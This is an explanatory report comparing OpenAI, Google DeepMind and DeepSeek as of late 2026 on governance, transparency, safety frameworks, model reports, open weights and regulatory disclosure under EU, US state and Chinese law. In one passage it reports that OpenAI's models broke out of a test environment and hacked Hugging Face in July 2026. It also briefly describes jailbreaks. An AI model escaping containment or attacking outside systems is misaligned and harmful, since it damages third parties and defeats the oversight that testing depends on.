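# Comparing OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek on Governance, Transparency, Safety Documentation and Openness

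## Three companies and what is being compared

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek are frontier developers, which means they build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A general-purpose model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text, code and images, and can then write, program, answer questions or operate other software without a separate version for each job. Almost none of the many people who use these models can see how the companies train them, test them or decide that they are fit to release. Outsiders have to rely on a public record of company announcements, policies, technical reports, corporate filings and press coverage, plus whatever independent testers find when they run the models. That record is much more informative on some questions than on others.

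### The three developers

OpenAI began in San Francisco in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk among its founders. It added a for-profit arm in 2019 to pay for computing. It reorganised again in October 2025, when the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a for-profit company in which Microsoft is a large shareholder. Its stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, 2026). Its main products are the ChatGPT assistant, the coding tool Codex, and an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. OpenAI sells its strongest models only as a service, running them on servers it controls, so customers never hold a copy. It released GPT-6 Astra in phases,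 starting in September 2026 (Ruberry, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026), and released its successor in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API on a single day in November. The company has released other models for download, notably the two gpt-oss models in August 2025.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with another in-house team, Google Brain, in 2023. The combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, is part of Google, whose parent is the listed company Alphabet. Erard (2026) reports in *Google revela nuevas pistas sobre cuándo llega Gemini 4* that Koray Kavukcuoglu is the laboratory's new head. Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page lists Gemini itself, Veo for video, Lyria for music, Genie for interactive worlds, and Gemma under the heading "Open models". The public can use Gemini through the Gemini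 app, Google Search and Google's developer tools.

Google has given its recent models to cybersecurity defenders before releasing them more widely. Gemini 4 Argon went to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026 (Mills, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, 2026) and to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). The stronger Gemini 4 Carbon went to cybersecurity defenders in late October and to paying users on 10 November, again thirteen days later. Presumably Google does this so that defenders can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tool.

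DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, is the youngest of the three. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with profits from High-Flyer, his hedge fund, which uses mathematics and AI to pick investments. Its R1 model set off a worldwide sell-off of technology shares in 2025 because investors began to doubt that powerful AI needed so many expensive chips, according to Griessel (2026) in *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*. DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026. Liang was still the largest backer in that round, with around 20 billion of some 50 billion yuan, and a source told Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, that the arrangement would leave him in charge of the company. A second round followed within months, and the partnership that holds those investors' shares has 17.3 percent of the company, according to Yicai Global's *China's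 DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*.

DeepSeek's products are a chat app and website, an API, and the models themselves. When it previewed its V4 models in April 2026, DeepSeek (2026) made them available through the app and the API, published a technical report and offered the models for download at the same time. It did much the same with V4.1 Flash in September.

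### The flagship models in December 2026

This comparison uses each company's flagship model, usually the most capable one that the public can use. OpenAI's flagship is GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects and Sol as its model for everyday work. Google DeepMind's flagship is Gemini 4 Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) calls "our strongest model" in *Gemini 4 Carbon*.

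Choosing a model to represent DeepSeek is harder. Its largest model, V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how a model responds. V4 Pro left its preview stage on 13 August. Four weeks later DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1 Flash, the smallest member of a new series at 552 billion parameters, and said it was better than V4 Pro on performance, cost and speed. The company announced that from 14 September it would send every API request for V4 Pro to V4.1 Flash until a V4.1 Pro was ready. It released an updated version of V4.1 Flash on 17 October, and its list of releases, which runs to 13 November, shows no newer model. The October version of V4.1 Flash is therefore the sensible choice until a V4.1 Pro is released, although it is odd to represent a company by a model whose name marks it as the light one.

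All three labels rest on the companies' own descriptions of their models, and a flagship may not be the model most people use. Google still recommends Argon over Carbon for most coding and office work, as Keverenge noted in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026), and OpenAI pitches Sol for daily use. Findings about Carbon or Astra may therefore not apply to the models most people use. Findings also become outdated quickly. All three companies released a new flagship, or a new version of one, between 17 October and 17 November 2026, so an undated comparison is of little use.

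### Four grounds of comparison

Governance covers who makes the decisions at a company, who can overrule them, and whose interests they have to serve. At OpenAI, for example, a nonprofit controls the business, so there are people at the top whose first duty is to a mission rather than to shareholders, and who could in principle refuse a profitable release. It is harder to determine from documents whether they would.

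Transparency is how much a company lets outsiders know about itself and its models. It varies from item to item, so it would make little sense to call DeepSeek simply "transparent" or "secretive". DeepSeek states the exact size of V4.1 Flash, including how many parameters are active when the model reads (8 billion) and when it writes (16 billion). But it had not disclosed the size of its second funding round by 20 November, and Yicai Global had to piece the investors together from business registration records. Griessel gives the round's total as about $15 billion, while The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* puts it at nearly $16 billion.

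Safety documentation is what a company publishes about the dangers of its models and its precautions against them. The two most important kinds are safety frameworks and model reports. In a safety framework, a company sets rules for which dangerous capabilities it tracks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and what it will do when a model reaches them. A model report, also called a system card or model card, accompanies a particular model and covers its abilities, its risks and the tests used to assess them.

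The framework and the model report are most useful side by side. For example, GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, as Horne reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A reader can look up in the framework what OpenAI promised to do at that level, then check the model report for evidence that it did so. A reader with only one of these documents couldn't compare what OpenAI did with what it promised.

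Openness concerns how much of a model other people can download, run and change. A model has open weights if its developer offers the trained parameters for download, with or without the training code and data. Google DeepMind releases the weights of Gemma but not Gemini. DeepSeek releases the weights of its main models, and the licence for V4.1 Flash permits commercial use (Franzen, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*, 2026).

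For example, customers who used V4 Pro through DeepSeek's API lost access to it when the company redirected the requests. Anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep running the model, and DeepSeek could not recall the copies. That permanence appeals to people who want independence from a supplier, but it worries people who think a dangerous model should be recallable. Hardware also limits who can run a downloaded model. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, V4.1 Flash would take up about 276 gigabytes, far more memory than an ordinary computer has.

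DeepSeek described its April release as "open-sourced". Open source AI is a stricter standard than open weights because it also requires training code, information about the data, and freedom to use, change and share the result. Openness also differs from transparency, although the two often occur together. A company can release a model's weights without disclosing the data used to train it, or describe a model in great detail without letting anyone download it.

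### Two meanings of accessibility

People use "accessibility" to mean two largely unrelated things. One is access, meaning who can use a model, where, at what price and on what terms. When Carbon came to Google Search in November, for example, Keverenge wrote that users needed a paid subscription and a personal Google account, had to be at least 18 and in a supported country, and faced a daily limit on use.

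The other is accessibility for disabled people, meaning whether a product works with aids such as screen readers, which read a page aloud to blind users, and meets published standards like the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. A product can be accessible in one sense but not the other. For example, a chatbot could be free in every country but unusable for blind people because its buttons have no text labels.

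A capable model does not guarantee an accessible product either. OpenAI promotes GPT-6 Astra as able to operate browsers and desktop programs for a user, which might help someone who cannot use a mouse, but that person still has to use the ChatGPT interface to ask for it.

### Disclosure, practice and behaviour

People often confuse three kinds of fact about AI companies. Disclosure is what a company publishes about itself or its models, accurate or not. Practice is what the company does, whether or not it discloses it. Model behaviour is what the model does when somebody uses it.

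A developer might have excellent disclosure, with a long and careful safety framework that promises outside experts six weeks with every major model before launch. If a competitor then announces a release date and managers cut the six weeks to three days, the developer's practice is now poor, though its published framework has not changed. The model may still refuse dangerous requests reliably, because the engineers trained it well or were lucky. It is just as possible for a company to publish almost nothing, test with great care, and still ship a model that will answer a forbidden question if the user rewords it.

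Disclosure, practice and behaviour each need different evidence. Anyone willing to read a company's documents can check what it discloses. Evidence of practice is scarcer and comes mostly from sources the company does not control, such as court filings, regulators' findings, business registers and the accounts of former staff. Checking behaviour requires running the model. For example, Horne reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals, better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When a developer publishes a result like that, it is disclosing something about behaviour, and an outside tester can try the same attacks to see if the result holds. Whether the developer ran its own tests as described is a question of practice, which prompting the model cannot answer.

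Behaviour also varies between products and versions of the same company's models. Griessel notes that DeepSeek's models are subject to censorship under Chinese law. But a business that downloads the weights can change the model's instructions or train it further. Its copy may then answer differently from DeepSeek's own app, so a test of one is weak evidence of how the other behaves.

### Who uses such comparisons

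Buyers mostly want to know what they will be relying on. Suppose a bank tested V4 Pro in August and built a service on it through the API. On 10 September, DeepSeek announced that it would route requests for V4 Pro to V4.1 Flash from 14 September, so the bank would have had four days' notice of a different model under the same name. Such a buyer cares more about notice periods, data handling and stable versions than about who sits on the board. A public body may also have a legal duty to buy software that disabled staff can use.

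Regulators check whether a company has met its duties. They can often demand documents that the public never sees, so a comparison of public documents mainly helps them decide where to look. Researchers need a fixed version of the model, ideally with its weights, and enough detail about the company's tests to repeat them.

Investors look at who controls a company and what could go wrong with its business. These concerns are current for DeepSeek, which is reportedly considering a stock market listing in Shanghai. The Information reported that state-backed institutions took part in its second funding round. One investor may see this state backing as protection and another as a limit on what the company can do. A foreign government choosing software for its offices may see it as a reason to avoid DeepSeek's products.

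## Choosing criteria that can be scored

Two people can read the same company documents and disagree about whether the company is transparent because one looked for the sources of the training data and the other for the number of users. An indicator removes this disagreement by fixing one specific question and a rule for what counts as a satisfactory answer. Two published indexes have scored all three companies on indicators, using quite different methods. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) adds up yes-or-no answers about what companies disclose. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, averages the judgements of seven experts.

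### Turning "transparent about training data" into a question

If a company said only that it trains its models on a wide range of good sources, the statement would be too vague for readers to use. They need to split the subject into narrower questions, such as where the data came from, how much there was, which languages it was in, what the company filtered out, or how it treated the people who labelled it. Wan and colleagues use 20 questions on data alone. Each of their indicators has a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer.

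The first indicator covers how the developer got its data. The notes list seven possibilities: existing public datasets, web crawling, data from the company's own products, data licensed from others, new data that people write or label, data that models generate, and anything else. To pass, a company has to say which of these it uses. In the example answer, an imaginary developer also names the methods it does not use. Otherwise a reader couldn't tell whether the company didn't use a missing method or chose not to disclose it.

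The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) applies this rule to o3, OpenAI's flagship model in the spring of 2025. OpenAI answered that it had trained the model on public information from the internet, information from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate". The scorers gave this answer zero because the exact methods were unclear. For example, public information could mean pages that OpenAI crawled or a dataset that someone else had compiled, and OpenAI did not mention data from other models.

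DeepSeek wrote more about its R1 model and got zero too. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* notes that the company said it had trained the underlying V3 model only on web pages and e-books. It also volunteered that some of those pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. But the scorers could not tell whether the e-books came from crawling or from an existing dataset, and DeepSeek had not fully explained what data it added to turn V3 into R1. Most readers would probably still find DeepSeek's account the more informative of the two.

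OpenAI passed the indicator on crawling, which requires a company to name its web crawler and give websites a way to opt out. Its crawler is GPTBot, and websites can opt out through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should avoid. DeepSeek failed. Its documentation for an earlier model mentions respecting robots.txt but doesn't name the crawler, and when somebody asked for the name on the code-sharing site GitHub, nobody answered.

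Pass rules can also specify how precise a disclosure must be. To pass on training data size, a company has to report the amount of each type of data to one significant figure, excluding anything it collected but never used. For languages, it has to list every language that makes up at least 1 percent of the text, give the proportions to two significant figures, and explain how it identified the languages. Without these requirements, a company could pass by saying "trillions of words, mostly English".

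Some of the rules are generous. One indicator covers the pay, location and protections of the people who produce training data, and a company gets the point if it says it doesn't know. That makes sense in an index of disclosure, since the admission is informative, but the point doesn't show that anyone treated those workers well.

The researchers also had to tighten rules that were too easy to meet. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point by clearly describing several capabilities, even if the description was incomplete. Wan and colleagues concluded that telling people a language model is capable of "text generation" helps nobody. Under the 2025 rule, a company must list the capabilities it specifically worked on in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds.

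Clear questions can still make a poor set if they overlap or don't distinguish between the companies. When questions overlap, a company can lose several points for one omission. OpenAI lost three points because it disclosed nothing about its sources of new human-made data, the instructions it gave those sources or the conditions of the workers. On other questions, every company gets the same score. All 13 companies in the 2025 index published terms of use and a change log, and none adequately reported how much of its test material was already in the training data. Such questions are useful for describing the industry, but they can't help anyone choose between OpenAI and Google.

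### One hundred yes-or-no questions

Wan and colleagues group their 100 indicators by stage of a model's life. The 34 upstream indicators cover what goes into a model, including data, computing, energy and money. The 30 model indicators cover the model's size and design, who has access to it, how the developer tested its abilities and risks, and how the developer handled its release. The 36 downstream indicators cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model, how the company enforces its usage rules and whether it reports incidents.

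The indicators in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) were drafted between January and March 2025 and reviewed by outside researchers and an advisory board. In late April, the team asked 23 companies to write reports answering all 100 questions. Only seven (30 percent) agreed, including OpenAI and Google, down from 74 percent the year before. They had four weeks to respond, or up to six if they asked for more time.

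DeepSeek did not write a report, so the researchers compiled one from its website, code pages, technical papers and filings with regulators. A Chinese-speaking team member handled the non-English material. An AI agent then searched the same company sources for anything they had missed, and the researchers checked what it found. Only official company communications counted, so a newspaper's account of DeepSeek's training data would not have affected its score.

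Two team members then independently scored every answer as 0 or 1. They agreed about nine times in ten and settled the rest by discussion. Each company received its draft scores and had a week to send a first reply, which often led to long email exchanges and video calls. DeepSeek took part at this stage. On average, companies clarified or corrected their answers on about 19 indicators and gained almost ten points. The final score is the number of points out of 100.

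This design's main advantage is that anyone can retrace the scoring. For each indicator, the published reports give the question, the scoring rule, the company's words and the scorers' reason, so a reader who thinks DeepSeek deserved the point on data acquisition can see where they disagree with the scorers. A company can also see what it would have to publish to get the point next time.

The drawback is that each point covers very little. A disclosure that narrowly misses the criterion scores the same as no disclosure, as happened with DeepSeek, and a company gets full marks for describing a bad practice. Adding up the points also gives every indicator the same weight, which is itself a judgment about importance. For example, data accounts for 20 points in the total and whistleblower protection for one.

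Scores also depend on who wrote the report. Companies that wrote their own scored about twice as high on average as those whose reports the researchers compiled. On 59 percent of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. Part of the explanation may be that secretive companies decline to take part. To test this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators based on things anyone could find, such as downloadable weights or terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of six on these, and the others averaged 3.5. That gap is much smaller than two to one, so it seems likely that DeepSeek lost some points only because it didn't write its own report.

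The index's researchers all work in the United States, and they acknowledge that some indicators may assume a Western model of accountability. Chinese companies, for example, may coordinate with their government in other ways. The index also has ties to Google. Its home institutions at Stanford have a partnership with the company, and one of the lead authors joined the company in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores. The paper discloses both ties and states that the Stanford partnerships did not affect the scoring.

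Comparisons between years are weak because the indicators changed. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and only nine were unchanged. A company's total may have fallen between 2024 and 2025 because it disclosed less or because the questions were harder.

### Seven experts and no fixed weights

The Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). Existential safety means preparation for future AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities and escape control. Thirty-five indicators came from the previous edition, so its results are easier to compare over time than the transparency index's. The two new ones cover serious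 safety incidents and military use.

Each indicator here is mainly a heading under which the institute's staff collected facts about nine companies, rather than a question with a pass rule. The facts came from company documents, safety tests, court cases and press reports. The staff also emailed the companies a 35-question survey about matters that firms seldom publish, such as how they protect whistleblowers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered it, but DeepSeek did not. Because the companies work under different laws, the staff added a summary of Chinese AI regulation for reviewers who knew mainly the American and European rules.

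The reviewers received this material on 3 June 2026. Each graded the domains closest to their expertise, giving every company a letter from A+ to F by judging it against a fixed standard rather than against the other companies. They could decide how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. Suppose three reviewers gave a company B, C+ and C for governance. On the American grade-point scale those letters are worth 3.0, 2.3 and 2.0, so the domain score would be their average, about 2.4. The institute then averages the six domain scores to get an overall grade.

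Experts can assess quality that a pass rule can't measure. On whistleblowing, Wan and colleagues ask only whether the company discloses a protection policy. The Future of Life Institute has three indicators, which cover how public the policy is, how good it is, and whether staff can in fact speak up without punishment. Its reviewers found that companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind had records that did not match their policies. They needed press reports to reach that conclusion, and could not have reached it just by checking whether a policy exists.

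The drawback is that readers cannot trace how a grade was reached. The institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes averages with selected comments, so a C could reflect general agreement or a split between an A and an F. Reviewers may also treat the same gap in the evidence differently. On governance at DeepSeek and two other companies, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation there. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgement and keeping them consistent.

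The index weights its six domains equally but sets no fixed weights within them. The governance domain has four indicators, and the information-sharing domain has ten. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each governance indicator would make up a twenty-fourth of the overall grade and each information-sharing indicator a sixtieth. Three of the four governance indicators are about whistleblowing and only one is about the company's legal structure and mandate, so a reader can't rely on OpenAI's governance grade to learn who controls the company.

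The institute's choice of indicators also reflects its own position. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. DeepSeek's failure to respond could therefore count against it directly, as well as leaving gaps in the information used for other indicators.

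### Which company, which model and which date

Wan and colleagues score "Google", while the Future of Life Institute grades "Google DeepMind", and this difference can affect the result. Google lobbies legislators and sells the products, and Alphabet has the shareholders. The institute's reviewers marked Google DeepMind down partly because Google's political conduct did not match the public statements of Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's chief executive at the time. They also cited lawsuits over Character.ai, a separate chatbot company with ties to Google. Someone interested only in the laboratory's research practices might leave out both the political conduct and the lawsuits.

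A sensible rule is to assign each question to the body that makes the relevant decision. Questions about voting power should be about Alphabet, those about government contracts usually about Google, and those about dangerous-capability tests about Google DeepMind. The same rule helps to separate OpenAI from its foundation and DeepSeek from its founder's hedge fund. Each answer should name the body it describes, so that readers do not mistake a laboratory's promise for its parent's.

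Some criteria apply to a whole company and others to a single model. OpenAI has one whistleblower policy, for example, but each of its models has its own training data. Scoring only the flagship model keeps the work manageable but can misrepresent the company. Google got no credit for open weights in the transparency index because the index scored Gemini, not the downloadable Gemma models. For openness, it therefore makes sense to assess the flagship first and list the company's other models separately.

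Dates are a bigger problem than either of these. Wan and colleagues chose o3, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 as the flagship models in May 2025 but published their scores in December, after OpenAI had released GPT-5. The scores are evidence of how the companies behaved in 2025, but they do not describe the current flagships.

The Future of Life Institute chose its companies partly from a public leaderboard as of 11 April 2026. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten that day, but the institute kept it for one more edition because it was still investing in advanced research. DeepSeek then released V4, too late to affect the selection. The institute stopped gathering evidence on 3 June and published the report in July. Gemini 4 and GPT-6 Astra came out after that, so the grades don't cover them either.

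Scoring companies at a cut-off date can also hide delays in publication. *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that Google published the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers took up the matter. Someone who checked only months later would have found both documents and missed that neither was available at launch. Whether a company published a model report by the day of release is therefore a stronger criterion than whether it has published one at all.

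### Thirteen questions and three labels

The table below lists the questions for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. They follow the four grounds of comparison and add ethical commitments, because a company with a clear chain of command and a thorough safety framework can still sell its models for purposes that many people object to. Neither index has an indicator on price or on access for disabled people, so those questions are new.

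| Ground | Question | What a specific answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who legally controls the company? | The people or bodies with deciding votes, and the source of their power |
| Governance | Who can stop a release? | A named body or post, and anyone who can overrule it |
| Governance | Is there a whistleblower policy? | The policy's text, with reporting channels and protection against retaliation |
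| Ethical commitments | Which uses does the company rule out? | Named uses, and how the company enforces the limits |
| Ethical commitments | What is its record against those limits? | Dated cases with documents behind them, and the company's response |
| Transparency | What went into the model? | Sources and amounts of data and computing for a named model |
| Transparency | How do people use it after release? | Figures on users, purposes or countries for a stated period |
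| Safety documentation | Is there a safety framework? | The capabilities it tracks, the thresholds, and the action at each |
| Safety documentation | Was there a model report at launch? | A report on that model, with risk results, by the day of release |
| Safety documentation | Which outsiders tested the model before release? | The testers' names, what they tested and what access they had |
| Openness | Can people download the weights, and on what licence? | The files and the licence terms |
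| Openness | Who can use the model, where and at what price? | Prices, countries, and age or account limits |
| Openness | Can disabled people use the product? | Results against a named standard for a named product, including known faults |

Each answer gets one of three labels. "Specific" means public evidence meets the description in the last column. "Partial" means relevant evidence exists but doesn't meet the full description. "Nothing found" means a search of the company's own pages and the main outside sources turned up no answer. A company with this label may still have, for example, an excellent whistleblower policy that only its staff can read.

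With three labels, OpenAI's sentence about the sources of o3's data would count as partial instead of scoring zero, as if OpenAI had said nothing. DeepSeek's longer account of R1 would also count as partial. Because the label covers different amounts of disclosure, it needs an accompanying sentence on what is missing. Converting the labels to numbers and adding them up would also be a mistake, because they don't show whether a missing price list matters as much as a missing safety framework.

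Rating evidence "specific" does not imply approval of what it describes. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews dangerous capabilities, and recommends removing that power. This is useful, specific evidence about who can stop a release. The question about a company's record needs the most care, because "nothing found" could mean that the company has kept its promises or that nobody has looked.

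A separate note records whether anyone outside the company has checked the answer and, if so, who they were and what they examined. Some answers are easy to check. Anyone with enough storage can download V4.1 Flash and confirm that the weights are there. Answers about training data are nearly impossible to check without the company's help, so even a detailed account may rest entirely on the company's word. A score in either index does not count as an outside check. The scorers working with Wan and colleagues judged whether a disclosure answered the question, not whether it was true, and the Future of Life Institute states that it has to assume official company reports are truthful.

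## Gathering public evidence under different disclosure laws

A "nothing found" label is only as reliable as the search behind it, and the places to search differ for each company. OpenAI and Google are subject mainly to American and European rules, and DeepSeek mainly to Chinese ones. Some of these rules require companies to publish documents, while others require them to file documents with a regulator that does not publish them.

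### A working order of sources

Legal filings are the best place to start, because companies must make them even when they are unflattering and can face penalties for errors. Alphabet is a listed company, so it files annual reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI has no such duty, but its nonprofit parent must file a yearly tax return that anyone can read. DeepSeek appears in Chinese business registration records, which is how the names of its new investors became public. A Shanghai listing would add a prospectus with audited accounts.

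Company documents (policies, model reports, technical papers, terms of use and price lists) come second. They are the main evidence for almost every question about disclosure, and staff at the Future of Life Institute preferred them to secondary reports where possible.

Court records are a third source. They can contain emails, contracts and sworn testimony that no company would choose to publish, but they also contain accusations. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. Confirming this would require OpenAI's internal records or a court's finding.

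Outside tests come fourth and press reports last. Journalists often uncover practices that companies have kept quiet, but articles also repeat one another. In October 2026, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relayed a Euronews story quoting a speech by Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg story based on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Only two of these four articles are original reporting, so a careful searcher would go back to the Euronews and Bloomberg stories.

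This is the order in which to search the sources, and it doesn't always match how reliable they are. A good outside test is better evidence of whether a model refuses dangerous requests than anything the company has filed.

### Dates, copies and versions

The notes should record when each document was issued, when it took effect, and when the searcher read it. Secondary accounts can disagree even about the first date. Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm, dates the signing of Illinois's new AI safety law to 7 July 2026, but two other firms give 6 July, in Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* reports that the governor signed on a Monday, which fits 6 July. A one-day error hardly matters here,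 but it could change the finding on whether a company published a model report by the day of release.

Web pages also need saving, because companies and governments edit them. The Future of Life Institute, for example, linked to an archived copy of the leaderboard it used to choose companies, so readers can still see the ranking. Free web archives store dated copies of most public pages. A downloaded copy of each PDF is also useful, because a company can replace the file without changing its address.

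A searcher who has two saved copies of a page can run them through a program that marks every difference. The list of companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI shows why this is better than comparing totals. Kroet (2025) counted about 26 companies among the first signatories in August 2025. A copy of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) stored in April 2026 has 28 names, and a copy of the same page from September has 21. Between the two copies, eight names disappeared, including Lawise and Humane Technology, and one, AI Studio Delta, was added, but the totals show only a net loss of seven.

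The Commission does not explain any of this on the page, and warns only that new signatories may take time to appear, so we cannot conclude that eight companies withdrew from the code. OpenAI and Google are in both copies, and DeepSeek is in neither.

### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The code is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Companies that provide general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Of these, only the training summary must be made public. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also deal with dangers such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

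These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate breaches or impose fines until 2 August 2026, as *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the new powers of the Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and fine the provider (Article 101). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

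The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. OpenAI and Google have signed the whole code. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, so listing companies only as "signed" or "not signed" can mislead. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. DeepSeek has not signed, but it still has to follow the Act and show its compliance by other means, so the missing signature is not evidence of a breach.

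A second voluntary code covers the labelling of AI-generated content. It is easy to confuse with the general-purpose code, which has a chapter called "Transparency", so any record of a signature should specify the code. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that about 190 organisations had signed the labelling code by early August, including OpenAI and Google but none of China's main model developers.

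The Act applies to DeepSeek because, as 高 notes, it covers companies outside the EU that supply the EU market. Releasing weights doesn't remove all of DeepSeek's duties. Huxiu explains that only fully open-source models without systemic risk are exempt, and only from some of the rules. The commentary sets the threshold for systemic risk at 70 billion parameters, which V4.1 Flash would exceed with 552 billion, but this figure should be treated with caution because the Act's presumption of systemic risk depends on the computing used in training. The Hellenic Copyright Organization, summarising the Commission's announcement, states that all providers must publish a training summary, so a searcher can look for the same document from all three companies.

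Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in late August that many developers had published only a thin summary or none. The AI Office had just sent its first formal requests for information. It asked about copyright at more than 30 companies that had either not published the training-data form or not answered informal questions. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they guard against theft, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor use after release. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

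Virkkunen did not name the recipients, so outsiders cannot tell whether DeepSeek is among them. If a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not replying. Private researchers have no such power to get answers, but nobody has to publish the replies the Commission receives.

OpenAI's position is clearer because of an incident in July 2026, when its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents OpenAI had volunteered insufficient and asked for more. By early December the Commission was assessing the reply, and according to Stanciuc it might open a formal investigation that month or in January. Lawyers disagree about whether it can, because the Act exempts research and the breach happened during testing. A formal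 case would probably leave more of a public record than an exchange of letters.

### Three American state laws

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois rules on audits. All three require a large developer to write, follow and publish a safety framework, or "frontier AI framework", that documents its procedures for managing catastrophic risks. Once such a law is in force, the fact that OpenAI or Google has published a framework is weak evidence of goodwill, so the comparison has to focus on what the framework contains.

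Other duties produce documents that the public may never see. Morrison Foerster notes that the Illinois law requires developers to report significant safety incidents and sets up confidential channels for employees with safety concerns. California also collects incident reports but exempts them from public-records requests. Rewind 93.5, a local station, reported before the signing that large developers would also have to file statements with Illinois naming their main contacts and places of business.

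Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its requirement for a yearly independent audit takes effect a year later, according to Latham & Watkins. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In a comparison made in December 2026, no company can be faulted for lacking a document that only Illinois requires.

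It is doubtful whether these laws apply to DeepSeek. The Washington Examiner reports that SB 315 covers frontier companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two states. The billions DeepSeek raised from investors this year don't count as revenue. As a private company, it doesn't have to publish its accounts, so outsiders can't readily check whether its revenue exceeds the threshold. Even if it does, a state attorney general may struggle to collect a penalty from a company in Hangzhou. For now, the lack of a safety framework from DeepSeek is a gap in the evidence, but nobody can call it a breach of state law without knowing the company's revenue.

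### China's filing and labelling rules

In China, DeepSeek must meet government requirements before it offers a service to the public. The Future of Life Institute's summary of Chinese regulation describes a layered system in which national laws and ministry rules are binding. These include the 2023 interim measures on generative AI services and the 2025 measures on labelling AI-generated content. Providers must file their algorithms, carry out a security assessment before launch, label what their models produce, keep records of where training data came from, and ensure the model refuses certain requests. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover, and regulators can also suspend a service or have app stores remove it.

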